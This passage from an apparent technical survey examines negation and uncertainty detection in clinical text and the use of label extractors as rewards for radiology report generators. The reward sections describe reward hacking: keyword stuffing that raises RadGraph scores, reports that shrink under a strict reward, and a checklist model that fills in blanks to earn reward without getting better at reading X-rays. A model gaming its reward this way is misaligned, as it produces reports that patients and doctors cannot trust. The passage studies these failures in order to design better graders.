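| Associated with someone else | Her brother has asthma. |

These labels distinguish several things that a factuality checker can easily confuse. "May be pneumonia" has its own label, so the software doesn't have to treat it as a weak "yes" or a weak "no". But each problem gets only one label, so the label for "Her brother may have asthma" can record that the asthma is her brother's or that it is uncertain, but not both. ConText can combine its properties, so it can record that a relative did not have a disease, but it can't record that a patient might have one. A complete description needs both separate properties and a value for uncertainty.

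### Marking the scope

NegEx and the i2b2 challenge both start from a medical term and ask whether the text negates it. *The BioScope corpus*, a collection of annotated biomedical texts, starts from the negative or hedging word. Annotators marked each such word and the stretch of text it applies to, as in this invented example:

The scan shows [no pneumonia or effusion], but the heart is enlarged.

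In *Negation's Not Solved*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) report that the collection contains 1,954 radiology reports, 1,273 scientific abstracts and nine full articles. They point out that marking scope also captures denials of things that no medical vocabulary lists, such as "patient is not feeling as much like a pariah today". This is useful for general text, where nobody can list in advance everything a writer might deny.

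Knowing the scope of a negation isn't always enough to tell what a sentence denies. In "This is not the source of the infection", the word "infection" lies within the scope of "not", but the patient still has an infection. A claim extractor would have to detect that the sentence denies a relation between two things and not the existence of either.

### One label for a whole report

A report may mention the same finding several times, but many uses of the data require a single label for each finding. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues built the CheXpert labeler in 2019 to produce such labels for more than 200,000 chest X-rays. It searches the radiologist's written conclusions for fourteen kinds of observation, using lists of phrases that radiologists helped to compile.

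The labeler then applies rules to each mention in a fixed order. It first looks for expressions of doubt that contain a negative word, such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", because the negation rules might otherwise read them as denials. It next looks for negations, and then for other expressions of doubt. A mention that matches none of these rules counts as positive. To combine the mentions of one finding, the labeler uses the first of these rules that applies:

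1. If any mention is positive, the label is positive.
2. If any mention is uncertain, the label is uncertain.
3. If any mention is negative, the label is negative.
4. If there is no mention, the label is blank.

Suppose a report says, "No pneumothorax. Possible small effusion. The heart is enlarged." The labeler marks pneumothorax as negative, effusion (fluid around the lung) as uncertain and an enlarged heart as positive. It leaves fracture blank because the report doesn't mention it. Blanks keep unmentioned findings separate from denied ones, but that distinction is lost if someone later converts the blanks into negatives.

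The order of the rules makes sense for a report that denies a collapsed lung on the left and describes one on the right. But it also means that a single missed "no" can override several correct readings. If a report denies a finding k times, and the labeler independently misreads each denial as positive with probability e, the chance of a false positive label is:

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If software misreads 5% of denials and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one misreading is 5% for a report with one denial and 14% for a report with three. A report that repeats its denial is thus more likely to get the wrong label. These errors matter more now that researchers use the labels as references and rewards for models that write reports.

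### Lower scores on unfamiliar notes

By 2014, published systems scored so high that many researchers considered clinical negation solved. Wu and colleagues tested this view on four collections of text: a public test set for NegEx, a set from the i2b2 challenge, SHARP (radiology and breast-cancer notes), and MiPACQ (clinical notes, encyclopedia articles and doctors' questions). They compared an unmodified version of NegEx with a classifier that learned from the words and grammar around each term. Both received the correct terms in advance, so the scores don't include errors in finding them. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

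| Method | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Classifier trained on one other collection (lowest–highest) | 58.6–74.7 | 80.7–82.6 | 61.2–71.9 | 59.3–95.4 |
| Classifier trained on all three others | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Classifier trained on the same collection | 93.5 | 93.6 | 73.6 | Not tested |

NegEx scored 33 points lower on SHARP than on its own test set. The SHARP figures are imprecise because its test portion has only 48 negated terms, but the classifier also did worse on unfamiliar collections. It did well on SHARP and i2b2 only after training on other documents from the same collection.

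Training on more data from other corpora didn't reliably improve negation detection. A classifier trained on i2b2 alone scored 95.4% on the NegEx test set, but one trained on i2b2, SHARP and MiPACQ together scored 69.9%. A fifth of the i2b2 training data worked about as well as all of it for predicting negation in SHARP and MiPACQ.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from different definitions of negation. The i2b2 annotators marked "afebrile" as an absent problem, while the other three teams did not count it because it has no separate negating word. Such built-in negatives made up about 8% of the negated terms in i2b2. The teams also disagreed about which kinds of term to mark and how many words a term should include. Wu and colleagues examined the length and type of the terms, the amount of training data and the surrounding words, and found that none of these fully explained the drop.

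Translating the rules causes further errors. Skeppstedt adapted NegEx to Swedish and tested it on 558 sentences with triggers. Recall was 81.9%, almost the same as in English, but precision was 75.2%, compared with 84.5% in English. The trigger "icke" ("non-") was wrong every time, because it forms part of disease names such as "icke allergisk astma" (non-allergic asthma). Another trigger, "utan", can mean either "without" or "but". Removing "icke" and adding a rule for "utan" raised precision only to 77.9%. The choice of annotator mattered even more, with precision at 69.0% and recall at 89.9% when measured against the labels of someone without medical training.

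Accuracy can vary within a single document. Elkin and colleagues tested their system on 41 patient records and found an overall recall of 97.2% and a precision of 91.2%. Average recall was 99% in the section that goes through the patient's symptoms one by one, but only 65% in the part of the assessment that lists problems and diagnoses. Doctors often reason about competing explanations in an assessment, so negations there may be less formulaic.

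### Rules, fine-tuned models and large language models

Many newer systems use BERT, a family of fairly small language models that developers can fine-tune to label words in context. Researchers have disagreed about whether these systems are better than rules. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* (2023), a systematic review, reports an F1 of about 0.90 for rule-based methods that detect negation and similar properties, but notes that they often need customising. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) says there is no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform ConText.

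In *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, Su, Babore and Kahn (2024) compared medspaCy, a rule-based toolkit, with CAN-BERT, a BERT model previously trained on other clinical notes. The test used 984 radiology reports from one US health system. Two medical students labelled 2,800 randomly chosen terms under a radiologist's guidance and found that about 14% were negated.

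| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| medspaCy | 0.795 | 0.356 | 0.492 |
| CAN-BERT | 0.785 | 0.768 | 0.777 |

The two systems found about the same number of negated terms, but medspaCy also wrongly marked 569 terms as negated, compared with 94 for CAN-BERT. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the students had instructions to label "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated. CAN-BERT's result is also slightly too favorable because Su and colleagues chose its decision threshold using the test data. Even so, these problems don't easily explain a sixfold difference in false negations. CAN-BERT's F1 was well below the scores above 0.9 that are common when training and test notes come from the same source.

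Rules can still improve a neural model's results. Argüello-González, Aquino-Esperanza and colleagues (2023), in *Negation recognition in clinical natural language processing*, first applied a Spanish version of NegEx, then used a small neural network to check only the terms that the rules had left as affirmed. On NUBes, a public collection of Spanish medical text, adding the rules raised recall from 0.76 to 0.93. The reported precision of 1.00 is meaningless because the test contained only negated and uncertain terms, which made false positives impossible. On the team's own notes, which also included affirmed terms, the rules raised F1 only from 0.83 to 0.85.

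#### A small general model in German

A general language model needs no training on labelled notes, which would be a great advantage if it were accurate. Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, tested this on German emergency-department notes, in which the models had to mark symptoms, body parts and expressions of negation. They compared a German biomedical BERT model that they had fine-tuned with two models that they did not train for the task: GLiNER, which finds types of terms that the user specifies, and Mistral-Nemo, a general model with 12 billion parameters.

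The F1 for negation was 0.84 for the fine-tuned model, 0.35 for GLiNER and 0.25 for Mistral-Nemo, which found only 16% of the negations. The researchers tested on just 15% of their 150 annotated notes, or about 22 notes, so the exact scores are uncertain. Their two annotators also disagreed often at first, with an F1 of 0.72 between them on 20 notes, and had to agree on rules for German compound words. The fine-tuned model could learn these rules from its training notes, while Mistral-Nemo had only a prompt with a few examples.

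Diaz Ochoa and colleagues tested one 12-billion-parameter model, which is not enough to support their conclusion that large language models are very limited for this kind of work. They acknowledge that a larger Mistral model would probably do better, but they did not use it because privacy rules required the software to run on the hospital's own servers.

#### Large models as teachers

Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, tested much stronger models. They used 6,000 English-language radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan, with 4,200 for training, 600 for deciding when to stop training and 1,200 for testing. They scored each system on whether it correctly recognised when twelve alert words, such as "fracture" and "tumor", occurred in negated text.

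The researchers gave GPT-5.3 Chat from OpenAI, Gemma 4 from Google and Qwen3.6-Plus from Alibaba instructions and ten examples, and had each model return the report with the negated parts removed. A program compared the result with the original to find the missing words. The researchers also used the large models for distillation, in which a large model labels the training reports and a small model learns from those labels instead of a doctor's.

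The table shows results averaged over three runs. The last column covers terse forms such as "(–) Metastasis", which the paper calls symbolic or telegraphic.

| Model | Source of training labels | F1 | Recall on terse negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Doctors | 0.985 | 0.968 |
| BERT | GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.949 | 0.661 |
| ALBERT | Doctors | 0.977 | 0.951 |
| ALBERT | GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.972 | 0.937 |
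| Bio_ClinicalBERT | Doctors | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT | GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.969 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | None | 0.974 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 4 | None | 0.957 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | None | 0.950 | 0.937 |

GPT-5.3 Chat performed almost as well as small models trained on thousands of doctor-labelled reports. Small models trained on at least 1,260 reports scored an average of 0.009 higher than GPT-5.3 Chat, a barely statistically significant difference. With 840 or fewer reports, the difference was not significant.

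GPT-5.3 Chat was significantly more accurate than the other two large models, but small models trained on its labels were not significantly better than those trained on theirs. GPT-5.3 Chat recognised 97% of the terse negations, while the BERT model trained on its labels recognised 66%. Weng and colleagues looked at 29 alert words that ALBERT got right after training on doctors' labels but wrong after training on GPT-5.3 Chat's. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same mistake in 13 of these cases and had been right in the other 16. A developer therefore has to test the small model separately on each kind of negation, not just check the large model's accuracy.

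Distillation is attractive mainly because it is cheap. GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes to process the 1,200 test reports and cost about $22, while a trained ALBERT model took under a minute and cost one cent. Labelling the training reports with GPT-5.3 Chat would cost less than paying an expert more than about $1.50 an hour to do it.

For plain radiology reports, a strong general model nearly matches a fine-tuned one without task-specific training, and both very probably outperform unmodified rules. The comparison with rules is indirect because Weng and colleagues did not include a rule-based system. They also had no reports from another hospital, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.3 Chat performs better on unfamiliar notes than a small model trained on local ones. None of these studies tested the most capable models now available.

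### What a claim checker can use

The most useful idea for a factuality checker is to store assertion status in its own field. An extractor could record the sentence "Marand did not study in Paris" as the content "Marand studied in Paris" with the status "absent". The verifier would then judge an affirmative claim, and a program could reverse the verdict if the status required it. The field also makes it possible to count extraction errors separately for affirmed, denied and uncertain claims, which the general-purpose evaluations of claim extractors did not do.

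Labels have to suit their purpose. Weng and colleagues designed theirs for a system that alerts doctors to dangerous findings, so they put statements that a finding is absent in the same category as statements that the radiologist couldn't assess it, for example because the patient moved during the scan. Neither should set off an alarm, so combining them is sensible in that setting. A factuality checker that combined them would treat "we could not tell" as "no", the error that CROWN-QA calls over-closure. Argüello-González and colleagues likewise combine negated, uncertain and recommended items. A developer who borrows a clinical labeler therefore needs to read its annotation rules as well as its accuracy figures.

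Tests should use text from a new source and report missed and false negations separately, because a single F1 score doesn't show which error is more common. Elkin and colleagues point out that a missed negation can lead to unnecessary medical tests, while a false one can hide an allergy.

Other parts of the clinical approach are harder to transfer to general prose. NegEx works as well as it does because doctors mostly deny items from a known vocabulary, using a few stock phrases. Even medical vocabularies have gaps, and Elkin and colleagues found that theirs lacked 205 of 2,028 negated concepts. General prose can deny almost anything, including relations between people, causes and entire events. Clinical denials also usually concern one patient at one time, whereas "No trial has tested this drug in children" covers every trial ever conducted. A label of "absent" doesn't show how much evidence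 would be needed to establish such a claim.

These systems identify what a clinician wrote and don't check whether it is true. If a radiologist overlooks a collapsed lung and writes "no pneumothorax", a perfect labeler outputs "negative", and finding the mistake requires looking at the X-ray.

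## What happened when clinical label extractors were used as rewards

A radiology report generator writes the text that a radiologist would otherwise dictate from an X-ray. Much of that text describes what is normal or absent. Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Radiology Report Generation* that reports contain many similar sentences about normal appearances, and that the few sentences about an abnormality can get lost among them. They also cite an estimate that 35% of reports express uncertainty. A reward that mishandles denials and hedges will therefore misjudge part of almost every report.

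During reinforcement learning, a program usually compares the generated report with the one the radiologist wrote for the same X-ray. Two good reports can use different words, so researchers often extract the clinical content of both and compare that instead.

### Three kinds of clinical reward

The simplest method compares medical terms. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) describes two rewards of this kind, which Miura and colleagues introduced in 2021. The first lists the terms in each report and computes F1 between the lists. Like other entity lists, these lists omit negation, so "no effusion" matches "small effusion".

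The second reward adds a contradiction check. For each matching term, the program takes the generated sentence that contains it and finds the most similar sentence in the radiologist's report. If an inference model then classifies the two sentences as contradictory, the term adds nothing to the reward. The check can fail if the program picks the wrong sentence. For example, it might compare "No effusion" with "No pneumothorax" instead of "Small effusion on the left" and miss the contradiction.

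The check affected what models learned. A generator trained on plain term matching scored 39.5 on that measure but only 34.8 when the check was applied. A generator trained with the check scored 38.5 without it and 37.9 with it, so it lost far less to contradictions. These figures are only a rough guide to how the check works, because some other models in the same paper score higher with the check than without it. The software must therefore also award credit in a way that this description leaves out.

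RadGraph is a collection of 500 chest X-ray reports in which radiologists marked the terms for body parts and observations, and the relations between them. Each observation is labeled "definitely present", "uncertain" or "definitely absent". Researchers trained a model on these reports to mark other reports in the same way. Delbrouck and colleagues built three rewards from these marks, each an F1 score. The first compares the terms and their labels. The second also compares whether each term has a relation to any other term. The third is the strictest and requires the relation itself and the term at its other end to match.

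The third method compares labels for whole reports. The rule-based CheXpert labeler and CheXbert, a neural model, both label each finding as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. These labels must then be converted into a score. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) uses the CheXpert labeler and counts a positive label as 1 and all the others as 0. Its score therefore can't distinguish a finding that the report denies from one that it hedges or never mentions.

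### What merging "absent" with "not mentioned" pays for

Suppose a radiologist's whole report is "Pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The table shows how five generated reports would score if the extractors made no mistakes and each finding counted as one term.

| Generated report | Terms only | Terms with contradiction check | RadGraph terms and labels | Positive labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
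| Pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pleural effusion. | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Pleural effusion. Pneumothorax. | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| No pneumothorax. | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Matching terms alone gives a report that falsely denies the effusion the same full score as one that gets both findings right. The contradiction check and the RadGraph labels correct this, and both score a false denial below an omission. That order makes sense because a doctor who reads "no effusion" has less reason to look again than one who reads nothing about it.

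Under the positive-only score, a true denial adds nothing, since the report that leaves out the pneumothorax still scores 1. A false denial lowers the score no more than an omission does. Training on this score alone would not encourage a model to write "no pneumothorax", or discourage it from writing "no effusion" when it had missed the effusion anyway. "Possible effusion" would also get the same score as "no effusion". One of the labeler's 14 categories is "no finding", so a report on a healthy chest can get credit for its overall conclusion, but not for each thing it rules out.

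Guo and colleagues tried CheXpert F1 as a reward, and training collapsed early every time. They attribute the collapse to the score varying widely between reports that the model wrote for the same X-ray. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model would learn about denials if training with this reward were stable.

### Very short reports and stuffed keywords

RadGraph ranks the five reports sensibly, but a model trained on it alone did badly. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) took an eight-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on chest X-rays and trained it further with four rewards: RadGraph, BERTScore, GLEU and RadCliQ. BERTScore and GLEU measure similarity of wording, and RadCliQ combines RadGraph and CheXbert with measures of wording. The team used GREEN, which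 counts errors and matching findings with a language model, only for evaluation.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |

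Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and improved only RadGraph F1, which rose by 1.1 points, less than it did with any of the other rewards. The gain may have been small partly because the reward was a stricter version of RadGraph F1 than the one reported in the table.

The strictness could also explain the short reports. If a generated report has G items, the reference has R and M of them match, then:

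F1 = 2M / (G + R)

Adding an item raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, or more than 10% at an F1 of 0.2. A stock phrase such as "no pleural effusion" should easily exceed that, but a detailed description may not if the term, label, relation and related term all have to match. Gundersen and colleagues don't print the short reports, so it is unknown whether stock denials were what the reports still contained, though the large drop in CheXbert F1 would fit that explanation. In the 2022 experiments by Delbrouck and colleagues, the strictest of the three RadGraph rewards also produced the lowest CheXbert F1, 51.4 compared with 59.4 and 62.2. All three still beat the model without reinforcement learning, which scored 44.8.

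Keyword stuffing is another way to exploit RadGraph. Guo and colleagues compare two candidate reports for a normal X-ray. One is a readable paraphrase of the radiologist's report and gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.50. The other is a jumble that includes "pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and gets 0.75, even though a reader can't tell which finding each "no" belongs to.

Guo and colleagues don't say that a trained model wrote the jumble, and their training results suggest that the model didn't learn to write this way. After training on RadGraph F1, the model's score on BLEU-4, which measures shared sequences of up to four words, rose slightly from 0.118 to 0.123. Widespread keyword stuffing would have lowered that score. The researchers chose BLEU-4 as their reward instead, which raised BLEU-4 to 0.143 and CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.506. But rewarding BLEU-4 discourages broken grammar more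 than it discourages reversed findings. Changing "no" to "a" affects at most four of a report's four-word sequences, so a long report can reverse a finding and still earn most of its reward.

Combining rewards seems safer than relying on RadGraph alone. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model, ARIVE, with RadGraph, two CheXbert rewards and a reward for looking at the right part of the X-ray. ARIVE outscored six other models on all seven automatic measures of clinical content. But when a radiologist graded 100 cases without knowing which model wrote each report, ARIVE averaged 3.47 out of 5, about the same as the 3.51 for Qwen3.5, a much larger general model. Both scored well below the original radiologists' reports, which averaged 3.88.

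### False denials in generated reports

A missed finding can be an omission or a false denial, and evaluations don't always separate the two. Huang and colleagues print the reports that ARIVE, Qwen3.5 and a specialised generator called PriorRG wrote for three X-rays. In one case, the radiologist described a small left effusion, but PriorRG reported no pneumothorax, focal consolidation or pleural effusion. In another, the radiologist wrote that small effusions might be present, but PriorRG reported "no definite pleural effusion". Huang and colleagues describe both errors as omissions, although PriorRG explicitly denied the first effusion and nearly denied the second.

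Qwen3.5 made a false absence claim, writing that a catheter was no longer visible when the radiologist had described where it ended. ARIVE made a subtler mistake by writing "Heart size is normal" when the radiologist had noted that low lung volumes obscured the size of the heart. This turns a feature the radiologist could not assess into a negative finding, a form of over-closure. Huang and colleagues selected the three cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

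The larger reviews in the same study don't provide a rate either. A radiologist found clinically significant errors in 8 of 100 ARIVE reports, and in 11 when reviewing them again with the model's written reasoning, but these counts combine false findings with omitted ones. A separate comparison measured how many findings from the reasoning reached the final report, but it included only positive and uncertain findings, so it would not have detected a denial that was left out of the report.

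The distinction also matters for automatic review. A false denial puts a wrong statement in the report, and judges like those Fox and colleagues tested are more likely to catch a wrong statement than an omission.

### Training a model to fill in a checklist

*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how findings left blank affect a reward. A checklist model takes a chest X-ray and marks each of 12 possible findings as present or absent, with a short note, or leaves it out. A checker that never sees the X-ray then decides whether the checklist supports a sentence from a radiology report. The checklist model isn't given the sentence, so it can't tailor its answers to it.

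Training worked as follows:

1. The checklist model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes 16 checklists for one X-ray.
2. A program puts the findings in a fixed order and enters every unmentioned finding as absent.
3. The training checker, a frozen copy of the same base model, judges the sentence from each checklist.
4. A checklist earns 1 if the verdict agrees with the label for that X-ray, and 0 if it doesn't.

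The second step, repairing the checklists automatically, was added to fix an earlier failure. At first, a checklist with any formatting error received no reward. The model learned to write valid checklists that covered all 12 findings, but the number it marked present hardly changed, and the researchers detected no improvement in the verdicts. Automatic repair removed the reward for correct formatting. It also meant that leaving out a finding had the same effect on the reward as marking it absent.

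#### Gains and false alarms

For evaluation, the researchers matched X-rays whose labels agree on 11 findings and differ on one. A sentence such as "No pleural effusion" agrees with the label of one X-ray in the pair and contradicts the label of the other. The main measure is the pair-level Youden index:

Y = share of label-consistent sentences accepted + share of label-inconsistent sentences rejected − 1

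A checker scores 0 if it gives the same verdict for both X-rays, whether accept or reject. The study also counts false alarms, where a checker rejects a sentence that agrees with the label.

The training checker and two checkers that had no role in training read the finished checklists. The two additional checkers were MedGemma, a medical model with four billion parameters, and a simple program that looks up the finding and counts a blank as absent. The table shows the average change in percentage points across three training runs, measured on 273 pairs from new patients.

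| Checker | Gain in Y | Change in false alarms | Upper bound on that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | +12.6 | −2.7 | +1.9 |
| MedGemma | +11.8 | +3.4 | +8.8 |
| Training checker | +6.6 | +6.8 | +11.2 |

Before reading any of these checklists, Vosoughi and colleagues set a criterion for the first two checkers. Each had to show a gain of at least five points that was clearly above zero, and the upper bound on its change in false alarms could be at most five points. Both gains passed, but MedGemma's upper bound was 8.8, so the data couldn't rule out a rise in false alarms of more than five points, and the criterion as a whole failed. Neither checker met the false-alarm limit on the validation pairs, which the researchers had used during development.

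The gains came from real information about the X-rays. When the researchers shuffled the checklists among images with the same kind of sentence, the rule-based score fell below its unshuffled value every time, in all three runs. But the model had learned only a few findings. It marked effusion on 67% of the validation X-rays labelled as having an effusion, up from 7% before training, and on 47% of those labelled as not having one, up from 1%. It still almost never marked pneumothorax or fracture.

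The trained checklists also did worse than having the base model examine the X-ray with the sentence already known. When the base model read the sentence first and reasoned step by step about the X-ray, it reached a Y of 16.1 with 18.6% false alarms. The trained checklists reached a Y of 10.6 with 55.9% false alarms when the training checker read them.

#### The same checklists in two formats

All of these results use the checklists as the model wrote them, with blanks left unfilled. The checklists averaged 10.4 findings before training and 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 in the three runs after it. On the validation pairs, the training checker's false alarms rose by 21.1, 10.5 and 4.2 points in those runs. The fewer findings the checklists contained, the more false alarms rose. Three runs can't establish a trend, but the order makes sense, because a checker that finds no entry for effusion may reject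 "No pleural effusion" even when the sentence is right.

In one example, the checklist listed only an enlarged area around the heart and the remark "No other abnormalities are visible in this radiograph." Both language-model checkers rejected the sentence "No pleural effusions." After the program recorded effusion as absent, both accepted it.

The researchers then ran both checkers on the same checklists in the training format. The next table shows the percentage-point gain in Y from training.

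| Pairs | Checker | Blanks kept | Training format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Training checker | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Validation | MedGemma | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| New patients | Training checker | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| New patients | MedGemma | 12.5 | 9.6 |

The format raised one checker's gain and lowered the other's. On the validation pairs, the two effects differed by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5), a comparison the researchers had planned before reading the checklists. A later comparison on the new patients gave a difference of 7.7 points. About three quarters of the 6.2 points came from entering the absences, and the rest, which could be chance, came from the fixed order. Evaluating this model with MedGemma and blanks would show almost twice the gain on the validation pairs that the training checker showed, even though both checkers were given identical checklists.

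#### Eight checkers and one blank

Six more models then read the same checklists. For findings that the validation checklist didn't mention, the table shows the percentage of negative sentences each checker accepted. The first number in each cell is for the checklist with blanks, and the second is for the checklist with those blanks entered as absent.

| Checker | Negative sentence agrees with the label | Negative sentence contradicts the label |
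|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0 → 80.0 | 1.3 → 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.0 → 99.0 | 44.3 → 96.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.0 → 97.0 | 49.4 → 89.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.0 → 99.0 | 54.4 → 96.2 |
| Training checker (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 64.0 → 99.0 | 65.8 → 97.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 79.0 → 99.0 | 71.8 → 97.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.0 → 100.0 | 79.7 → 97.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 97.0 → 99.0 | 83.5 → 97.5 |

When given blanks, models accepted between 1% and 97% of label-consistent negatives. Model size doesn't explain the range, since the Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters accepted 1%, 91% and 56%. Gemma-3-4B treated a blank as a lack of evidence almost every time, while Phi-4-mini nearly always treated it as a "no".

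Most checkers accepted correct and incorrect negatives at similar rates. The training checker accepted 64.0% of correct negatives and 65.8% of incorrect ones. Recording unmentioned findings as absent raised both rates to nearly 100%, which reduces false alarms but lets through almost every incorrect negative about an unmentioned finding. If the checklist doesn't mention a finding, a checker has little basis for telling correct negatives from incorrect ones, however it interprets the blank.

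Telling the checkers how to interpret a blank helped only some of them. Vosoughi and colleagues added a sentence stating that any finding missing from the list was absent. The training checker partly followed it, but MedGemma, OLMo-2 and Phi-4-mini showed no clear response. On the validation pairs, the format effects for the training checker and MedGemma still differed by 7.4 points. Marking the blanks "not assessed" raised the training checker's false alarms on denials by 20.0 points, compared with 15.8 points for leaving them blank, which is reasonable for a checker that requires evidence.

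The researchers also asked the two main checkers to quote the relevant checklist entry or write "not listed". When the validation checklist didn't mention the finding, the training checker wrote "not listed" in 78% of cases. MedGemma never did, and in 42% of cases the evidence it quoted was the sentence it was supposed to be checking.

#### A penalty for blanks

The original reward did not penalize a model for leaving out absent findings. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another checklist model, listed only the one finding it marked present, down from an average of 2.2 findings before training. This result comes from a single run, which produced no detectable gain in Y.

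In a follow-up with the original checklist model, the researchers charged for omissions:

reward = verdict reward − 0.25 × (unmentioned findings / 12)

The reward could not fall below zero. A checklist that led to a correct verdict but left out six findings would earn 0.875 instead of 1. All three runs learned to list all 12 findings on every validation checklist. The training checker's false alarms rose by 5.5 points less than in the matching runs without the penalty, but the rule-based program's rose by 3.5 points more. No checker showed a detectable improvement in Y.

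The model had filled in the blanks without getting better at reading X-rays. In one run with the penalty, it marked a finding as present on 46% of the X-rays where, according to the label, the report correctly denied that finding. The rate was 28% in the matching run without the penalty. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest crediting correct statements of presence and absence separately, but they didn't test such a reward.

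#### Everyday photographs

The checkers might disagree because of the models themselves rather than anything about radiology. To test this, the researchers used 516 pairs of everyday photographs that differed in whether one of 20 kinds of object was present. Two untrained models listed the objects they detected, and two checkers, the training checker's model and Gemma-3-12B, judged statements about single objects. Counting unlisted objects as absent changed the measured difference between the listing models by nearly the same amount under both checkers (a gap of −0.7 points, interval −2.1 to 0.7).

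This null result shows only that the effect doesn't appear everywhere. The listing models were right about the object in question in about 95% of photographs, so a blank rarely hid an error. The test also involved no training, simpler sentences and a different second checker, and it doesn't show which of these differences removed the effect.

#### Labels taken from reports

Every figure in the study depends on labels that the CheXpert labeler extracted from the radiologists' text. No radiologist reviewed the X-rays for the study. If the original radiologist overlooked an effusion, or the labeler mislabeled a negated finding, the model could lose reward for a correct checklist, and the evaluation would also mark that checklist wrong.

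The labels also leave out details that the sentences contain. A report might describe a heart as mildly enlarged, while the label records only that it is enlarged. On checklists filled in directly from the labels, the rule-based program scored a perfect Y of 100, but the training checker scored 68.5 and MedGemma 53.4. Some of the checkers' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable, because they rejected details that the checklist never mentioned. The new patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, so the gains may not carry over to another hospital's X-rays and reports.

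## Designing and testing a grader that handles negatives

No published grader appears to handle denials, absence claims, hedges and omissions all together. Researchers have tested some of the necessary parts separately, and the rest can be worked out from the errors existing graders make. The table gives a procedure and the state of the evidence for each step.

| Step | What the developer does | Status |
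|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record each claim's content, polarity, certainty, scope and subject in separate fields | Tested in clinical software, proposed for general text |
| 2 | Check a denial by looking for evidence on the affirmative version | Proposed |
| 3 | Accept an absence claim only if the source is complete for its scope | Tested with prompts on three models, but not as a reward |
| 4 | Use one rule for silence in training and evaluation | The choice changes measured results, but nobody has tested whether a fixed rule improves training |
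| 5 | Score affirmatives and negatives separately against a list of required points | Proposed |
| 6 | Score hedges with a proper scoring rule | Tested, with mixed results on long answers |
| 7 | Test the checker on matched pairs | Tested as a way to evaluate checkers |
| 8 | Monitor negative claims during training | Partly tested |

### A record for each claim

Instead of a list of sentences, the extractor fills in a record with five fields.

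| Sentence | Content | Polarity | Certainty | Scope | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marand did not study in Paris. | Studied in Paris | Denied | Stated as fact | Her whole life | Ilse Marand |
| Her brother may have studied in Paris. | Studied in Paris | Affirmed | Possible | His whole life | Marand's brother |
| Except for one term in Riga, Marand did not teach botany. | Taught botany | Denied | Stated as fact | Her career, except one term in Riga | Ilse Marand |
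| No trial has tested this drug in children. | A trial tested the drug | None exists | Stated as fact | All trials in children to date | The drug |

This format draws on clinical assertion labels, but its separate fields can also describe combinations, such as a relative who may have a disease. The extractor is less likely to drop exceptions because it can record them in the scope field.

A developer can test the records by having a program turn each one back into a sentence, then asking a model whether the original and rebuilt sentences follow from each other. Checking only whether the rebuilt sentence follows from the original would miss a claim that is too weak, such as "not both" in place of "neither".

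The developer should also run the extractor twice on the same text. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Extracting five fields per claim leaves more room for such differences.

### Verdicts on denials and absence claims

For a denial, the verifier receives only the affirmative content, "Marand studied in Paris", and a program reverses the verdict. HallDetect, the checker by Oukelmoun and colleagues, has a scoring method that suits this step, although they did not design it for denials. It splits the source into pieces of five different sizes, at most 31 in all, and looks separately for the piece that most strongly supports the claim and the piece that most strongly contradicts it:

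score = strongest support − strongest contradiction

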